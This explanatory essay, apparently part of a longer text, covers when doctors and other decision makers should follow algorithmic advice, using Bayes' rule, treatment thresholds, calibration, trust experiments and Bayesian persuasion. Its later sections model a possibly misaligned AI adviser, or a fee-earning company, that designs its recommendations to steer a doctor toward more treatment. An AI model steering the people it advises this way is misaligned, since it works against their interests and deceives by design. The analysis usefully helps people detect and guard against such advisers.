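# When to follow an algorithm's advice: trust, distrust and the design of recommendations

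## Signals, probabilities and the threshold for treating

Clinical decision support is software that gives a doctor an assessment of a patient and leaves the decision to her. The assessment may be a probability of disease, a coloured label or an instruction such as "refer". ADNEX, for example, is a statistical model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between an extensive operation and a conservative one. Judges who consult risk-assessment tools and recruiters who consult résumé screeners similarly have to decide whether to act on the advice.

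Research on that choice comes from several fields. Physicians and statisticians worked out how probable a disease should be before treatment makes sense. Economists study what information is worth and what happens when its supplier has interests of its own. Psychologists and computer scientists run experiments on what people do with advice. Economists start by treating the decision to follow advice like any other choice, whose merit depends on what the advice reveals about the case, what the person already knows and what the adviser wants. One small example can introduce most of the tools needed to make that precise.

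### A thousand patients

Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients, 200 of whom need a certain treatment, and she cannot tell which. Treating a patient who needs it is worth +1, treating one who does not is worth -1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) uses these payoffs in an economic model of an AI-assisted treatment decision.

The share of patients in need, 20%, is the base rate. When the doctor knows nothing else about a patient, it is also the prior, the probability of need before any advice arrives. With only the prior to go on, she does best to treat nobody, because treating everyone would bring 200 gains and 800 losses, a net loss of 600.

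Now an algorithm examines the patients. It flags 80% of those who need the treatment and 10% of those who do not.

| | Need treatment | Do not need it | Total | Share in need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 | 67% |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 | 5% |
| All patients | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

The first two entries in the last column are posteriors, the probabilities of need after the doctor sees the algorithm's signal. If she treats only the flagged patients, she gains 160 - 80 = 80. With perfect knowledge she would gain 200, so the algorithm provides two-fifths of the possible gain.

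The chance that a flagged patient needs treatment is 67%, though it is easy to mistake the 80% for that chance. Trained people often make this kind of mistake. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study of 160 gynaecologists who had to infer the probability of breast cancer after a positive screening mammogram. When they were given the information as conditional probabilities ("80% of those in need"), 21% got it right. After training in how to turn such figures into counts of patients, 87% did. Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies, and they are the reason for starting with a table.

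The general rule behind the table is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Odds compare the patients who need treatment with those who do not, so a prior of 20% is odds of 200 to 800, or 1/4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often the flag appears among patients in need than among the others. Here it is 80% / 10% = 8. The posterior odds for a flagged patient are 1/4 × 8 = 2. This means two patients in need for every one who is not, which gives the 67% in the table. For a patient without a flag, the ratio is 20% / 90% = 2/9, and the odds fall to 1/18, a probability of about 5%.

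Suppose another clinic adopts the same algorithm, but only 50 in 1,000 of its patients need the treatment. The prior odds are 1/19, the flag still multiplies them by 8, and the posterior probability is about 30%. The algorithm detects as well as before, yet a doctor who treated every flagged patient would now help 40 people and needlessly treat 95.

### How sure is sure enough

Whether 67% is enough depends on the stakes. Let *B*, the benefit, be how much better off a patient in need is with the treatment than without it, and let *H*, the harm, be how much worse off the treatment leaves a patient who does not need it. If the probability of need is *p*, treating gains *pB* on average and loses (1 - *p*)*H*. Treating is the better choice when the gain exceeds the loss, which means when

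*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. In the example, benefit and harm both equal 1, so the threshold is 50%. Flagged patients, at 67%, are above it, and the rest, at 5%, are well below. Pauker and Kassirer introduced the idea to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of malaria care in rural Burkina Faso. Their formula, 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), gives the same threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives it from the values of the four possible outcomes.

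Thresholds differ widely between diseases. A clinician may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but she will want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Both examples come from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe a common threshold of 10% for ADNEX. A surgeon who adopts it accepts up to nine needless extensive operations for each one that removes a cancer. Clinicians consulted from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%.

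Because of that spread, an algorithm's accuracy alone cannot show that a doctor should follow its advice. In the example of the 1,000 patients, if the harm of needless treatment is three times the benefit of correct treatment, the threshold rises to 75%. The flagged patients, at 67%, fall below it, so the doctor should treat nobody. If the benefit is instead nineteen times the harm, the threshold is 5%. The exact figure for the patients without a flag is 5.3%, so she should treat everyone. In both cases she should ignore the algorithm, although its accuracy has not changed.

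Djulbegovic and colleagues, who helped develop the threshold model, concede that clinicians have not used it widely, because its thresholds often look implausible beside what doctors do. They attribute this partly to misuse. The formula assumes that the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent, which is false when the "disease" is the very event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot in someone who has already had one. In such cases they take the underlying condition as certain and set a threshold on the risk of the event, equal to the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. If a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, and a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth giving when the untreated risk exceeds 2.5%. They also let patients weigh harms and benefits differently, so two doctors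 can respond in opposite ways to the same flag and both be right. These points do not change the logic of the simple example, where need is a fixed fact about each patient.

### What a signal is worth

A signal is any output of the algorithm whose probability depends on the true state of the case. The flag is a signal because it appears eight times as often for patients in need as for the others. A score is a numerical signal, usually a probability. A recommendation is a signal that names an action, such as "treat".

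A recommendation has somebody's threshold built into it. If the software prints "treat" for every patient above 10%, a doctor whose own threshold for this patient is 40% cannot tell from the recommendation whether the probability is 12% or 90%. The built-in threshold may not even have a medical basis. Van Calster and colleagues object to choosing the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity (the share of patients in need whom the algorithm flags, plus the share of the others whom it does not flag). This amounts to using the base rate as the threshold. In the example, it would mean treating anyone above 20%, even though treatment is expected to do more harm than good for every patient below 50%.

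A score avoids the difficulty only if it is calibrated, meaning that the predicted risk matches the share of patients who turn out to have the condition. Of 100 patients given a risk of 10%, for example, ten have it. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk. The two were almost equally good at ranking patients from low to high risk, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. With a treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A score that is calibrated in one population may also not be calibrated in another. An algorithm that displays "67%" beside each flag is calibrated among the original 1,000 patients but greatly overestimates the risk in the second clinic, where the true figure is 30%.

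Calibration alone does not make a score useful, though. An algorithm that gives each of the 1,000 patients a score of 20% is perfectly calibrated, but the doctor learns nothing from it.

That score lacks informativeness, which is how far a signal moves beliefs. The standard way to compare two signals comes from the statistician David Blackwell, who proved the central result in the early 1950s. One signal is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first can produce the second. Suppose a faulty screen reverses the flag at random for one patient in ten. The doctor then sees flags on 148 patients in need and 144 others. The posterior after a flag drops from 67% to 51%, and the gain from following drops from 80 to 4. By Blackwell's theorem, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states and proves, this relation holds exactly when the first signal is at least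 as useful for every possible decision. A doctor would therefore never be better off with the faulty screen, whatever the benefits and harms of treatment.

The ordering cannot rank many pairs of signals, a limitation that *Weighted Garbling* (2024) aims to relax. For example, a more cautious algorithm than the original might flag only 50% of the patients in need but just 1% of the others. With a threshold of 50%, the cautious algorithm is better, because following it brings 100 - 8 = 92, against 160 - 80 = 80 for the original. If correct treatment is instead worth 9, the threshold falls to 10% and the original algorithm brings 160 × 9 - 80 = 1,360. Under the cautious one, even patients without a flag have an 11% chance of need, so the doctor treats everybody and ends up with 1,000. Which algorithm is better therefore depends on the threshold, and a hospital that buys one for all its departments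 may be buying the wrong one for some of them.

The doctor usually has private information, which is whatever one side knows about the case and the other does not. In the clinical example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), the physician notices that the patient looks fatigued, while the AI draws on patterns in a large body of past records. The paper defines the value of a signal as the improvement it allows when used as well as possible, which for the flag is 80 per 1,000 patients. The value is never negative, because a rational user can always ignore the signal. But a doctor with her own evidence no longer starts from 20%, and what the flag adds depends on how much of it she had already worked out.

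### Trust as something people do

In this research, "trust" can mean an attitude or a behaviour, and the two don't always match in practice. Many psychologists use John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust in automation as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. They measure it with questionnaires. Other researchers count how often people do what the machine recommends and call that trust too. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue that this behaviour is better called "reliance", and that nobody can safely infer one from the other.

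In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss two-answer questions with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and the students saw the correct answer after each round. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but on the fifth and last question, which they had felt unsure about from the start, they followed it 61% of the time. This is odd because, with only two possible answers, an adviser who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, since the students could pick the other answer.

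In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, stated trust had a correlation of 0.425 with following the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. The reported correlations within the groups that saw different kinds of explanation were negative. These results are hard to reconcile with the overall figure and do little to support the use of questionnaires. In their review of 22 experiments, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note recent evidence that trust measures do not show whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice.

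Here, trust means letting the advice determine the action, and distrust means acting as if there had been no advice. Both terms refer to behaviour because the patient's outcome depends on what the doctor does, not on how much trust she reports, and because the theory predicts actions. For a similar reason, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, measured agreement with recommendations as more direct evidence of what people do.

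Simple agreement can mislead, however. The doctor in the example would have withheld treatment from the 760 unflagged patients anyway, so only her decisions about the 240 flagged patients show whether she trusts the algorithm. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) accordingly defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own choice. Defining trust by behaviour also has a drawback, since a doctor who thinks the software is rubbish but follows it because her hospital insists counts as trusting it.

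### When the adviser also chooses

So far we have treated the algorithm's 80% and 10% as fixed, like the sensitivity of a blood test. But if the party behind the advice wants something from the doctor, it may choose those numbers to influence her. Suppose a company controls the flags and earns a fee for each treatment. If the doctor treats every flagged patient, the company does best to flag all 1,000. But then a flag leaves the probability of need at 20%, and she should stop treating flagged patients. Her best response depends on how the company assigns flags, and the company's best way to assign them depends on her response, so we have to work out both together. Economists look for an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies, one for the recommender and one for the human, that are each best given the other, with beliefs consistent with both. Fudenberg and Liang treat an AI adviser as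 a player of this kind, which may share the aims of the person it advises or be misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from hers. In the company's case, there is an equilibrium in which the company flags every patient and the doctor treats none of them. She is right to ignore a flag that everyone gets, and as long as she would also leave an unflagged patient untreated, the company gains nothing by flagging more honestly.

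## When a rational person should follow the advice

When the company flagged every patient, its flags became worthless. Suppose instead that the algorithm's error rates are fixed and the doctor knows them. She can then compare the probability that a patient needs treatment, given each recommendation, with her treatment threshold. The advice is worth following if that probability is above the threshold after "treat" and below it after "do not treat".

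The original algorithm passes this test, because the doctor's threshold of 50% lies between the 5.3% chance of need without a flag and the 67% chance with one. Any other doctor with a threshold in that range should also follow its advice.

Advice can be informative and still not worth following. Suppose the algorithm flags 80% of the patients in need, as before, but 30% of the others instead of 10%. It now flags 160 patients who need the treatment and 240 who do not, so a flagged patient has a 40% chance of needing it. That is twice the base rate but still below the threshold, so a doctor with no other evidence rightly ignores the flag and treats nobody. If she followed it, she would gain 160 and lose 240, leaving her patients worse off than without the software. A researcher who counted how often she acts on flags would record complete distrust, even though she had made no mistake.

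A rational person should follow the flag if the prior odds times the flag's likelihood ratio exceed the odds at the threshold. With prior odds of 1/4 and a threshold of 50% (odds of 1), the likelihood ratio must be above 4. The original algorithm meets this with a ratio of 8, but the worse one has a ratio of only 2.7. In the clinic where only 5% of patients need the treatment, the ratio would have to exceed 19, so a rational person should not follow even the original algorithm's flag.

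### The doctor's own evidence

Doctors usually have more information than the flag. Suppose this doctor also examines every patient, and the examination is negative for 15% of the patients in need and 50% of the others. A negative examination then has a likelihood ratio of 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. For a flagged patient with a negative examination, the odds of being in need are 1/4 × 8 × 0.3 = 0.6, a probability of 37.5%, so she should override the flag.

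| | Need treatment | Do not need it | Share in need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, positive examination | 136 | 40 | 77% |
| Flagged, negative examination | 24 | 40 | 37.5% |
| Not flagged, positive examination | 34 | 360 | 9% |
| Not flagged, negative examination | 6 | 360 | 2% |

She gains 136 - 40 = 96 if she treats only the patients in the first row, compared with 80 if she follows every flag. Her overrides leave 24 patients without a treatment they need and spare 40 others unnecessary treatment.

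Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if, among patients in need, a negative examination is as common with a flag as without one, and the same holds among the other patients. Suppose instead that the examination result was one of the algorithm's inputs, and that the algorithm gives this patient a score of 67%, which is the right probability for patients with exactly the same inputs. The negative result has already lowered the score, so the doctor should follow the algorithm. If she multiplies the odds by 0.3, she counts the result twice, arrives at 37.5% and wrongly withholds the treatment.

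So two doctors can see the same 67% and the same negative examination, do opposite things and both be right, because one hospital's software uses examination results and the other's does not. (With a bare flag the matter is murkier. Even if the examination went into the algorithm, the flag lumps together patients just above the cut-off and patients far above it, and a negative examination suggests that this one was near the cut-off.)

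Average accuracy is therefore not enough to decide whom to follow in a given case. A doctor who relied on the examination alone would treat nobody, because even a positive result means only a 30% chance of need. The algorithm is a much better guide, but the doctor is still right to override 64 of its 240 flags.

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, built an AI assistant around the same point. Their participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers fitted simple decision rules to each participant's early answers, let the participant correct the rules, and used them to estimate how often the participant would be right on similar cases. The assistant then compared that estimate with the AI's chance of being right. In an experiment with 293 people, participants relied on the AI more appropriately with each of three ways of using the comparison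 than with the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong.

Following whichever party is more likely to be right agrees with Bayes' rule when the two answers are equally probable beforehand, the stakes are equal and the evidence is independent. Medical decisions often meet none of these conditions. Following only one party also discards the other's evidence, which can make the decision much worse.

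### What the advice adds

Write *v* for the value of a signal when the doctor uses it as well as possible, *A* for the AI's signal and *H* for what the human already has. Amin and colleagues define the marginal value of the advice as

*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) - *v*(*H*)

In the example, the flag alone is worth 80, the examination alone is worth nothing, and the two together are worth 96. The marginal value of the flag is therefore 96 for a doctor who can examine patients, compared with 80 for one who cannot. A doctor's own information can also reduce the value of advice. An expert who has read the same X-ray as the algorithm gains almost nothing from its output, though a novice might gain a good deal.

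Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio *v*(*A* | *H*) / *v*(*A*) can take any value from zero upwards. To show how large it can get, they imagine a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the algorithm each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. Among a million people, the algorithm flags 700 of the sick and 9,990 of the healthy, so a person it flags has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. The doctor and the algorithm both flag 490 of the sick and about 100 of the healthy, so a person flagged by both has an 83.1% chance.

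If the treatment threshold is 50%, neither party's flag is worth anything alone, but together they justify treatment. The ratio of the algorithm's marginal value to its value alone is then undefined, because its value alone is zero. Lowering the threshold to just under 6.5% makes the ratio finite. Suppose correct treatment has a value of 1 and needless treatment a value of -0.07. Treating everyone the algorithm flags then yields 700 - 699.3 = 0.7 per million people, and so does treating everyone the doctor flags. Treating only those flagged by both yields about 483. The algorithm's marginal value is therefore nearly 700 times its value alone, and moving the threshold still closer to 6.5% can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

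A hospital that compares products by their accuracy alone is therefore measuring *v*(*A*), but its doctors benefit from *v*(*A* | *H*). A new version of the software may score higher only because it has become better at something the doctors already do well.

These cases differ largely in information overlap. Amin and colleagues model the world as a pool of equally informative cues, and the human and the AI each receive some of them. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. If the algorithm uses ten cues and the doctor knows five of them, the overlap is 0.5. For a person who combines the evidence perfectly, the AI's marginal value rises with its capability and falls with the overlap and with the person's own expertise.

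Overlap also makes the algorithm's new evidence harder to use. Suppose the doctor also has ten cues, five of them shared with the algorithm, so that together they hold fifteen different ones. The algorithm shows only a single average that mixes old and new evidence, so even a perfectly rational doctor cannot fully separate what it adds from what she already knew. Under the model's formula, the best possible combination of its average with hers is worth only about 13.3 cues.

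The same model implies that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, provided each new version draws more cues at random from the same pool. New sensors or kinds of records would change the pool, as Amin and colleagues acknowledge, so a hospital could not safely assume that last year's overlap still applies.

### Why free information should not hurt

In these examples, a doctor who used the algorithm well was never worse off for having it. This is a general result. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the result from a 1967 proof by the statistician I. J. Good back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

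The argument is short. Sort the patients by the signal they receive. Within each group the doctor can choose the action that is best for that group, and one of her options is to do what she would have done without the signal. No group can do worse on average, so the total cannot fall. If *U*(*a*) is the value of action *a* and *s* is the signal, then

E[max over *a* of E[*U*(*a*) | *s*]] ≥ max over *a* of E[*U*(*a*)]

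The gain is strictly positive when some signal would change what she does. With the original algorithm, it comes entirely from the flagged group, where treating brings 80 instead of 0. With the worse algorithm, no signal changes her action, so the gain is zero. The result holds only on average, since following the original algorithm still gives 80 people a treatment they do not need and leaves each of them worse off.

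This argument depends on all of its premises, and any of them can fail in a hospital. The information must cost no money and take up none of the doctor's attention. Her other evidence must also stay the same, because if a flag leads her to skip the examination, she may lose more information than the flag provides.

She must also know how the flag relates to need and to her own evidence. A doctor who moves to the clinic with the 5% base rate and still takes a flag to mean a 67% chance of need will do more harm than good by following it. Without the algorithm, she would have treated nobody and avoided that loss. This premise also excludes an adviser who changes the rule for assigning flags without her knowledge.

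The doctor has to be a Bayesian, meaning she revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule and acts on the result. A doctor who treats shared evidence as independent, an error economists call correlation neglect, does not meet this condition.

The last premise is that her aims match those of whoever designs the system. Suppose the hospital weighs benefit and harm equally, but the doctor's own threshold for treating is 30%. Without advice she treats nobody, since 20% is too low even for her. With the worse algorithm, where a flag means a 40% chance, she treats all 400 flagged patients. She considers this an improvement, but by the hospital's standard it is a loss of 80, so the hospital would have done better to hide the flags from her. Fear of blame can also make her aims differ from the hospital's.

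### When a calibrated score is not enough

The hardest of these premises to satisfy may be that the person has correct information about how the algorithm relates to their own evidence. Developers usually supply a calibrated score instead and expect people to rely on it more when it is higher. This approach can fail, although it seems sensible. In an example with 200 patients, a doctor has formed a low or a high suspicion about each one before she sees the score.

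| | Score of 40% | Score of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Low suspicion | 5 of 50 in need | 40 of 50 in need |
| High suspicion | 35 of 50 in need | 20 of 50 in need |

The score is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients with a score of 40% need treatment, as do 60 of the 100 with a score of 60%. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, since 55% of patients with high suspicion need treatment, compared with 45% of those with low suspicion. But when the score and the suspicion are both high, only 40% of patients need treatment. This could happen if an old scar looks like the disease both on the scan and to the doctor.

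With a threshold of 50%, the best policy is to treat only the patients on whom the doctor and the algorithm disagree, for a gain of 30 + 20 = 50. A doctor will not do this if a higher score or a stronger suspicion always makes her more willing to treat. Her best option is then to treat everyone except the 50 patients for whom both are low, for a gain of 40.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that infinitely many situations of this kind exist. They call a person rational if more confidence, her own or the AI's, never makes her less inclined to act. This definition is narrow, because a Bayesian who had the table would read off the right action. They argue that nobody is likely to discover a policy so contrary to common sense.

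Their remedy is human-alignment. A score is aligned with a person's confidence if the probability of need never falls when one of them rises and the other rises or stays the same. Under perfect alignment, no policy does better than the best commonsense one. If the probability sometimes falls, but never by more than α, the best commonsense policy loses at most 2.5α per patient with the payoffs used here.

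One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the person's confidence, which computer scientists call multicalibration. In the example, the algorithm would show 10% or 80% when the doctor's suspicion is low, and 70% or 40% when it is high. The algorithm could do this only if she entered her opinion before seeing the score.

The evidence that alignment helps real people is still modest. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks, including naming the city in a photograph. People with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only on the city task, where alignment was best. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so the authors urge caution.

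Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) followed this up in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* with a card game for 703 people. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and then saw a calibrated AI's probability and could change the guess. The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards players saw. When a player's first guess was not the best one, players in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. But these groups had also seen different cards, which may have affected the result. In a cleaner comparison, which kept the selection of cards the same and realigned the AI's score by multicalibration, the gain was about 2 percentage points.

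People might also learn an awkward pattern from experience. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how fast this could happen. A person with four levels of confidence who sees 13 possible scores faces 52 combinations, and in the worst case has to learn about each separately. Under perfect alignment she needs to learn only four cut-off scores, one for each level of confidence. In simulations on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, learning algorithms that assumed alignment had smaller losses than one that did not, except on a task about predicting incomes. But the learner has to see the outcome whatever she decides, and a doctor who withholds a treatment often never finds out whether it would have worked.

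Well-calibrated scores may not be the best for teaching people either. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. All practised with the same AI, which was right 94% of the time. One group saw well-calibrated and therefore very confident probabilities, another saw cautious and badly calibrated ones, and a third saw only labels. In a later test without the AI, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities was better calibrated than before. Its accuracy had improved no more than the other groups', so its members had probably learned to be less sure of themselves, not how to tell the cells apart.

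### Combining two opinions without knowing how they are related

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers all fixed rules that turn two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. It shows that any rule that does not always defer to the same party can be less accurate than the least accurate party, depending on how the parties' judgments are related. The only exception is that a rule may depart from its usual party when another is completely certain. A doctor who does not know how her judgment and the algorithm's are related therefore has no guarantee that a simple rule, such as averaging the two probabilities or siding with whichever party is more confident, will do at least as well as the less accurate of the two.

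An example with 240 patients, built by the method of their proof, shows what goes wrong.

| Doctor's probability | Algorithm's probability | Patients | In need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 30 | 0 |
| 40% | 70% | 30 | 0 |
| 70% | 100% | 70 | 70 |
| 100% | 70% | 70 | 70 |
| 40% | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 100% | 40% | 20 | 20 |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, of the 100 patients to whom the doctor gives a 70% probability, 70 need treatment. Acting alone with a threshold of 50%, each party makes the right decision for 190 patients. If the more confident party decides instead, the one who says 70% prevails in the first two rows, and all 60 patients in those rows get a treatment they do not need. This rule gives the right decision for only 180 patients, fewer than either party alone, and averaging the probabilities gives the same result.

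This happens because each party's probabilities are calibrated on their own but may not be once the other's are known. The doctor's 70% is correct on average, but when the algorithm shows 40%, the true figure is zero. Someone who knew this would get all 240 patients right. Each party could therefore learn a great deal from the other, but knowing that both are calibrated is not enough to work out how. A calibrated 100% is an exception because no further evidence can change it. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest that one party make the decisions and the other step in only to correct obvious errors.

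The theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee, and its examples are deliberately unfavourable, so a simple rule may still do well in a particular hospital. It also covers only yes-or-no decisions judged by the number of correct answers. If the goal is an accurate probability, judged by squared error, averaging the two parties' estimates never does worse than the less accurate party. The result would also not apply if the parties' errors were independent or if records showed how their past judgments were correlated.

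De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* for a decision maker who wants the best result she can guarantee in the worst case. She knows how each source relates to what she wants to find out, but not how the sources relate to each other. If there are two possible states and two actions, she should use only the single best source. In their example, health officials have to decide who gets a Covid treatment when half the patients have Covid and half have flu. The officials know how often each disease causes a cough and how often it causes a fever, but not how often the two symptoms occur together. Going by the cough alone guarantees a payoff of 8.5 and going by the fever alone guarantees 6.5, and no rule that uses both can guarantee more than 8.5. With more than two actions, using several sources can guarantee a higher payoff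 than using one, with each source used for the comparison between actions it is best at.

For the 1,000 patients, the theorem implies that a cautious doctor who has no idea how her examination and the flag are related should follow every flag and ignore her examination. Following every flag guarantees a gain of 80, while overriding the flag when the examination is negative could gain anything from 50 to 160. The gain is 50 if all 30 patients in need with a negative examination are flagged and none of the 80 patients flagged by mistake has a negative examination. If the doctor knows that the examination and the flag are independent, she should override the flag when the examination is negative, which gains 96. A doctor who doesn't know how they are related could still reasonably override if she thought the worst case improbable, since Bayesian reasoning doesn't require her to plan for it.

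## A recommender with its own aims and a known rule

Suppose the algorithm's designer is again a company that earns a fee for each treatment, but it must now publish the rule for when the algorithm recommends treatment and keep to it. This is called commitment, which means that the designer fixes the rule, and the doctor knows it, before any patient arrives.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much such a designer can achieve, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, while the judge wants to convict only the guilty, who make up 30% of defendants. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and by law must report everything they reveal. By choosing the right investigation, he can get a rational judge to convict 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent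 and that he designed the investigation to win convictions.

### Perfect adherence, no benefit

The same numbers can describe a clinic where 300 of 1,000 patients need a treatment. The payoffs and the 50% threshold are also unchanged, so without advice the doctor treats nobody. The algorithm correctly identifies who needs the treatment. Its published rule is to recommend treatment for all 300 of them and for 300 of the other 700, picked at random.

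| | Need treatment | Do not need it | Total | Share in need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Treat" | 300 | 300 | 600 | 50% |
| "Do not treat" | 0 | 400 | 400 | 0% |
| All patients | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |

When the algorithm recommends treatment, the patient has a 50% chance of needing it, which is just enough for the doctor to follow the recommendation. At 50% she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then does what the designer wants. She would have a strict reason to follow if the algorithm recommended treatment for 299 of the patients who don't need it instead of 300. She treats 600 patients, gaining 300 from those who need treatment and losing 300 from those who don't, so her payoff is zero, the same as with no advice. If the algorithm had identified the patients who needed treatment, she would have gained 300.

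The designer cannot get her to treat more than 600 patients, because she treats a group only if at least half of it needs treatment, and only 300 patients do. In general, if the base rate *p* is below the threshold *t*, the designer can get her to treat up to a share *p*/*t* of all patients.

The doctor follows all 1,000 recommendations, and each time this is her best choice given what she knows. Yet on average her patients are no better off than they would be without the software, so a high rate of adherence does not show that advice is valuable. Accuracy is not much better evidence, because the recommendations are correct for 700 patients and a rule of never treating anyone would be correct for the same number.

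An ordinary cut-off can have the same effect as picking patients at random. Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, describe an online platform that wants to sell a product whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The customer benefits only if the quality is above 3/4. The platform does best to reveal only whether the quality is above 1/2, because products above 1/2 have an average quality of 3/4. A customer who learns that the quality is above 1/2 then buys, and on average gains nothing. If quality is read as the probability that a patient needs treatment, the platform corresponds to software that prints "treat" for everyone above 50%, and the customer to a doctor whose threshold is 75%.

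A doctor who is more willing to treat gets worse information. If her threshold is 40%, the designer can recommend treatment for 450 patients who do not need it along with the 300 who do. She treats all 750, though each has only a 40% chance of needing treatment. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that bringing the two sides' aims closer together can reduce how much the sender reveals.

### The obedience constraint and the concave envelope

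Suppose the rule recommends treatment for a share *a* of the patients in need and a share *b* of the others. The doctor follows "treat" if

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 - *p*)*b*) ≥ *t*

and she follows "do not treat" if the probability of need after that recommendation is at most *t*. Economists call these conditions obedience constraints. In the example, *a* = 1 and *b* = 3/7, and the left-hand side is exactly 50%.

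Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the designer loses nothing by considering only rules that meet these constraints. The designer can replace each message in any set of messages with the name of the action it leads to, and the doctor will still want to take that action. Under the resulting rule, the doctor therefore always follows the recommendation.

To find the best rule, they graph the designer's payoff against the doctor's posterior. In the example, the payoff is 0 when the posterior is below 50% and 1 otherwise. Bayes' rule requires only that the posteriors average out to the prior. Here 60% of patients have a posterior of 50% and 40% have a posterior of zero, which averages to the prior of 30%. By mixing posteriors, the designer can reach any point on a straight line between two points of the graph. The concave envelope, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph,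 gives the designer's best average payoff at each prior. It rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the probability goes from zero to 50%, and then stays flat. At the prior of 30% its height is 0.6, which corresponds to the 600 treatments.

Even a designer with different aims does best to disclose everything if the graph is convex. If it is concave, disclosing nothing is best. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a lobbying group that can fund a study for a politician, who then chooses a policy on a continuous scale. The group's favourite policy is a weighted average of what is best for society and a fixed, extreme target. The group does best to fund a fully revealing study if what is best for society has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less than half, however extreme the target is. A doctor choosing a dose might be in a similar position. In the treatment example, by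 contrast, the designer benefits from the sharp jump at 50%, where a tiny change in the doctor's belief turns a refusal into a treatment.

### What the doctor's own evidence protects

Because a recommendation to treat leaves the doctor undecided, even a little evidence of her own can help. Suppose she can do the examination described earlier. It is negative for 15% of patients who need treatment and 50% of those who don't, and its errors are independent of the algorithm's. Among the 600 patients recommended for treatment, it is positive for 255 who need treatment and 150 who don't. If she treats only those patients, she gains 105. The examination alone would be worth nothing, because without the algorithm a patient with a positive result has only a 42% chance of needing treatment.

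But a designer who knows how accurate the examination is can change the rule, even without seeing the results. The designer's best rule now recommends treatment for all 300 patients who need it and 510 who don't. The doctor treats only those whose examination is positive, 255 from each group, and her gain is back to zero.

A weaker examination protects her better. Suppose it is positive for 60% of patients in need and 50% of the others.

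| Doctor's examination | Recommended: in need | Recommended: not in need | Treated | Doctor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 300 | 600 | 0 |
| Weak | 300 | 240 | 540 | 60 |
| Strong | 300 | 510 | 510 | 0 |

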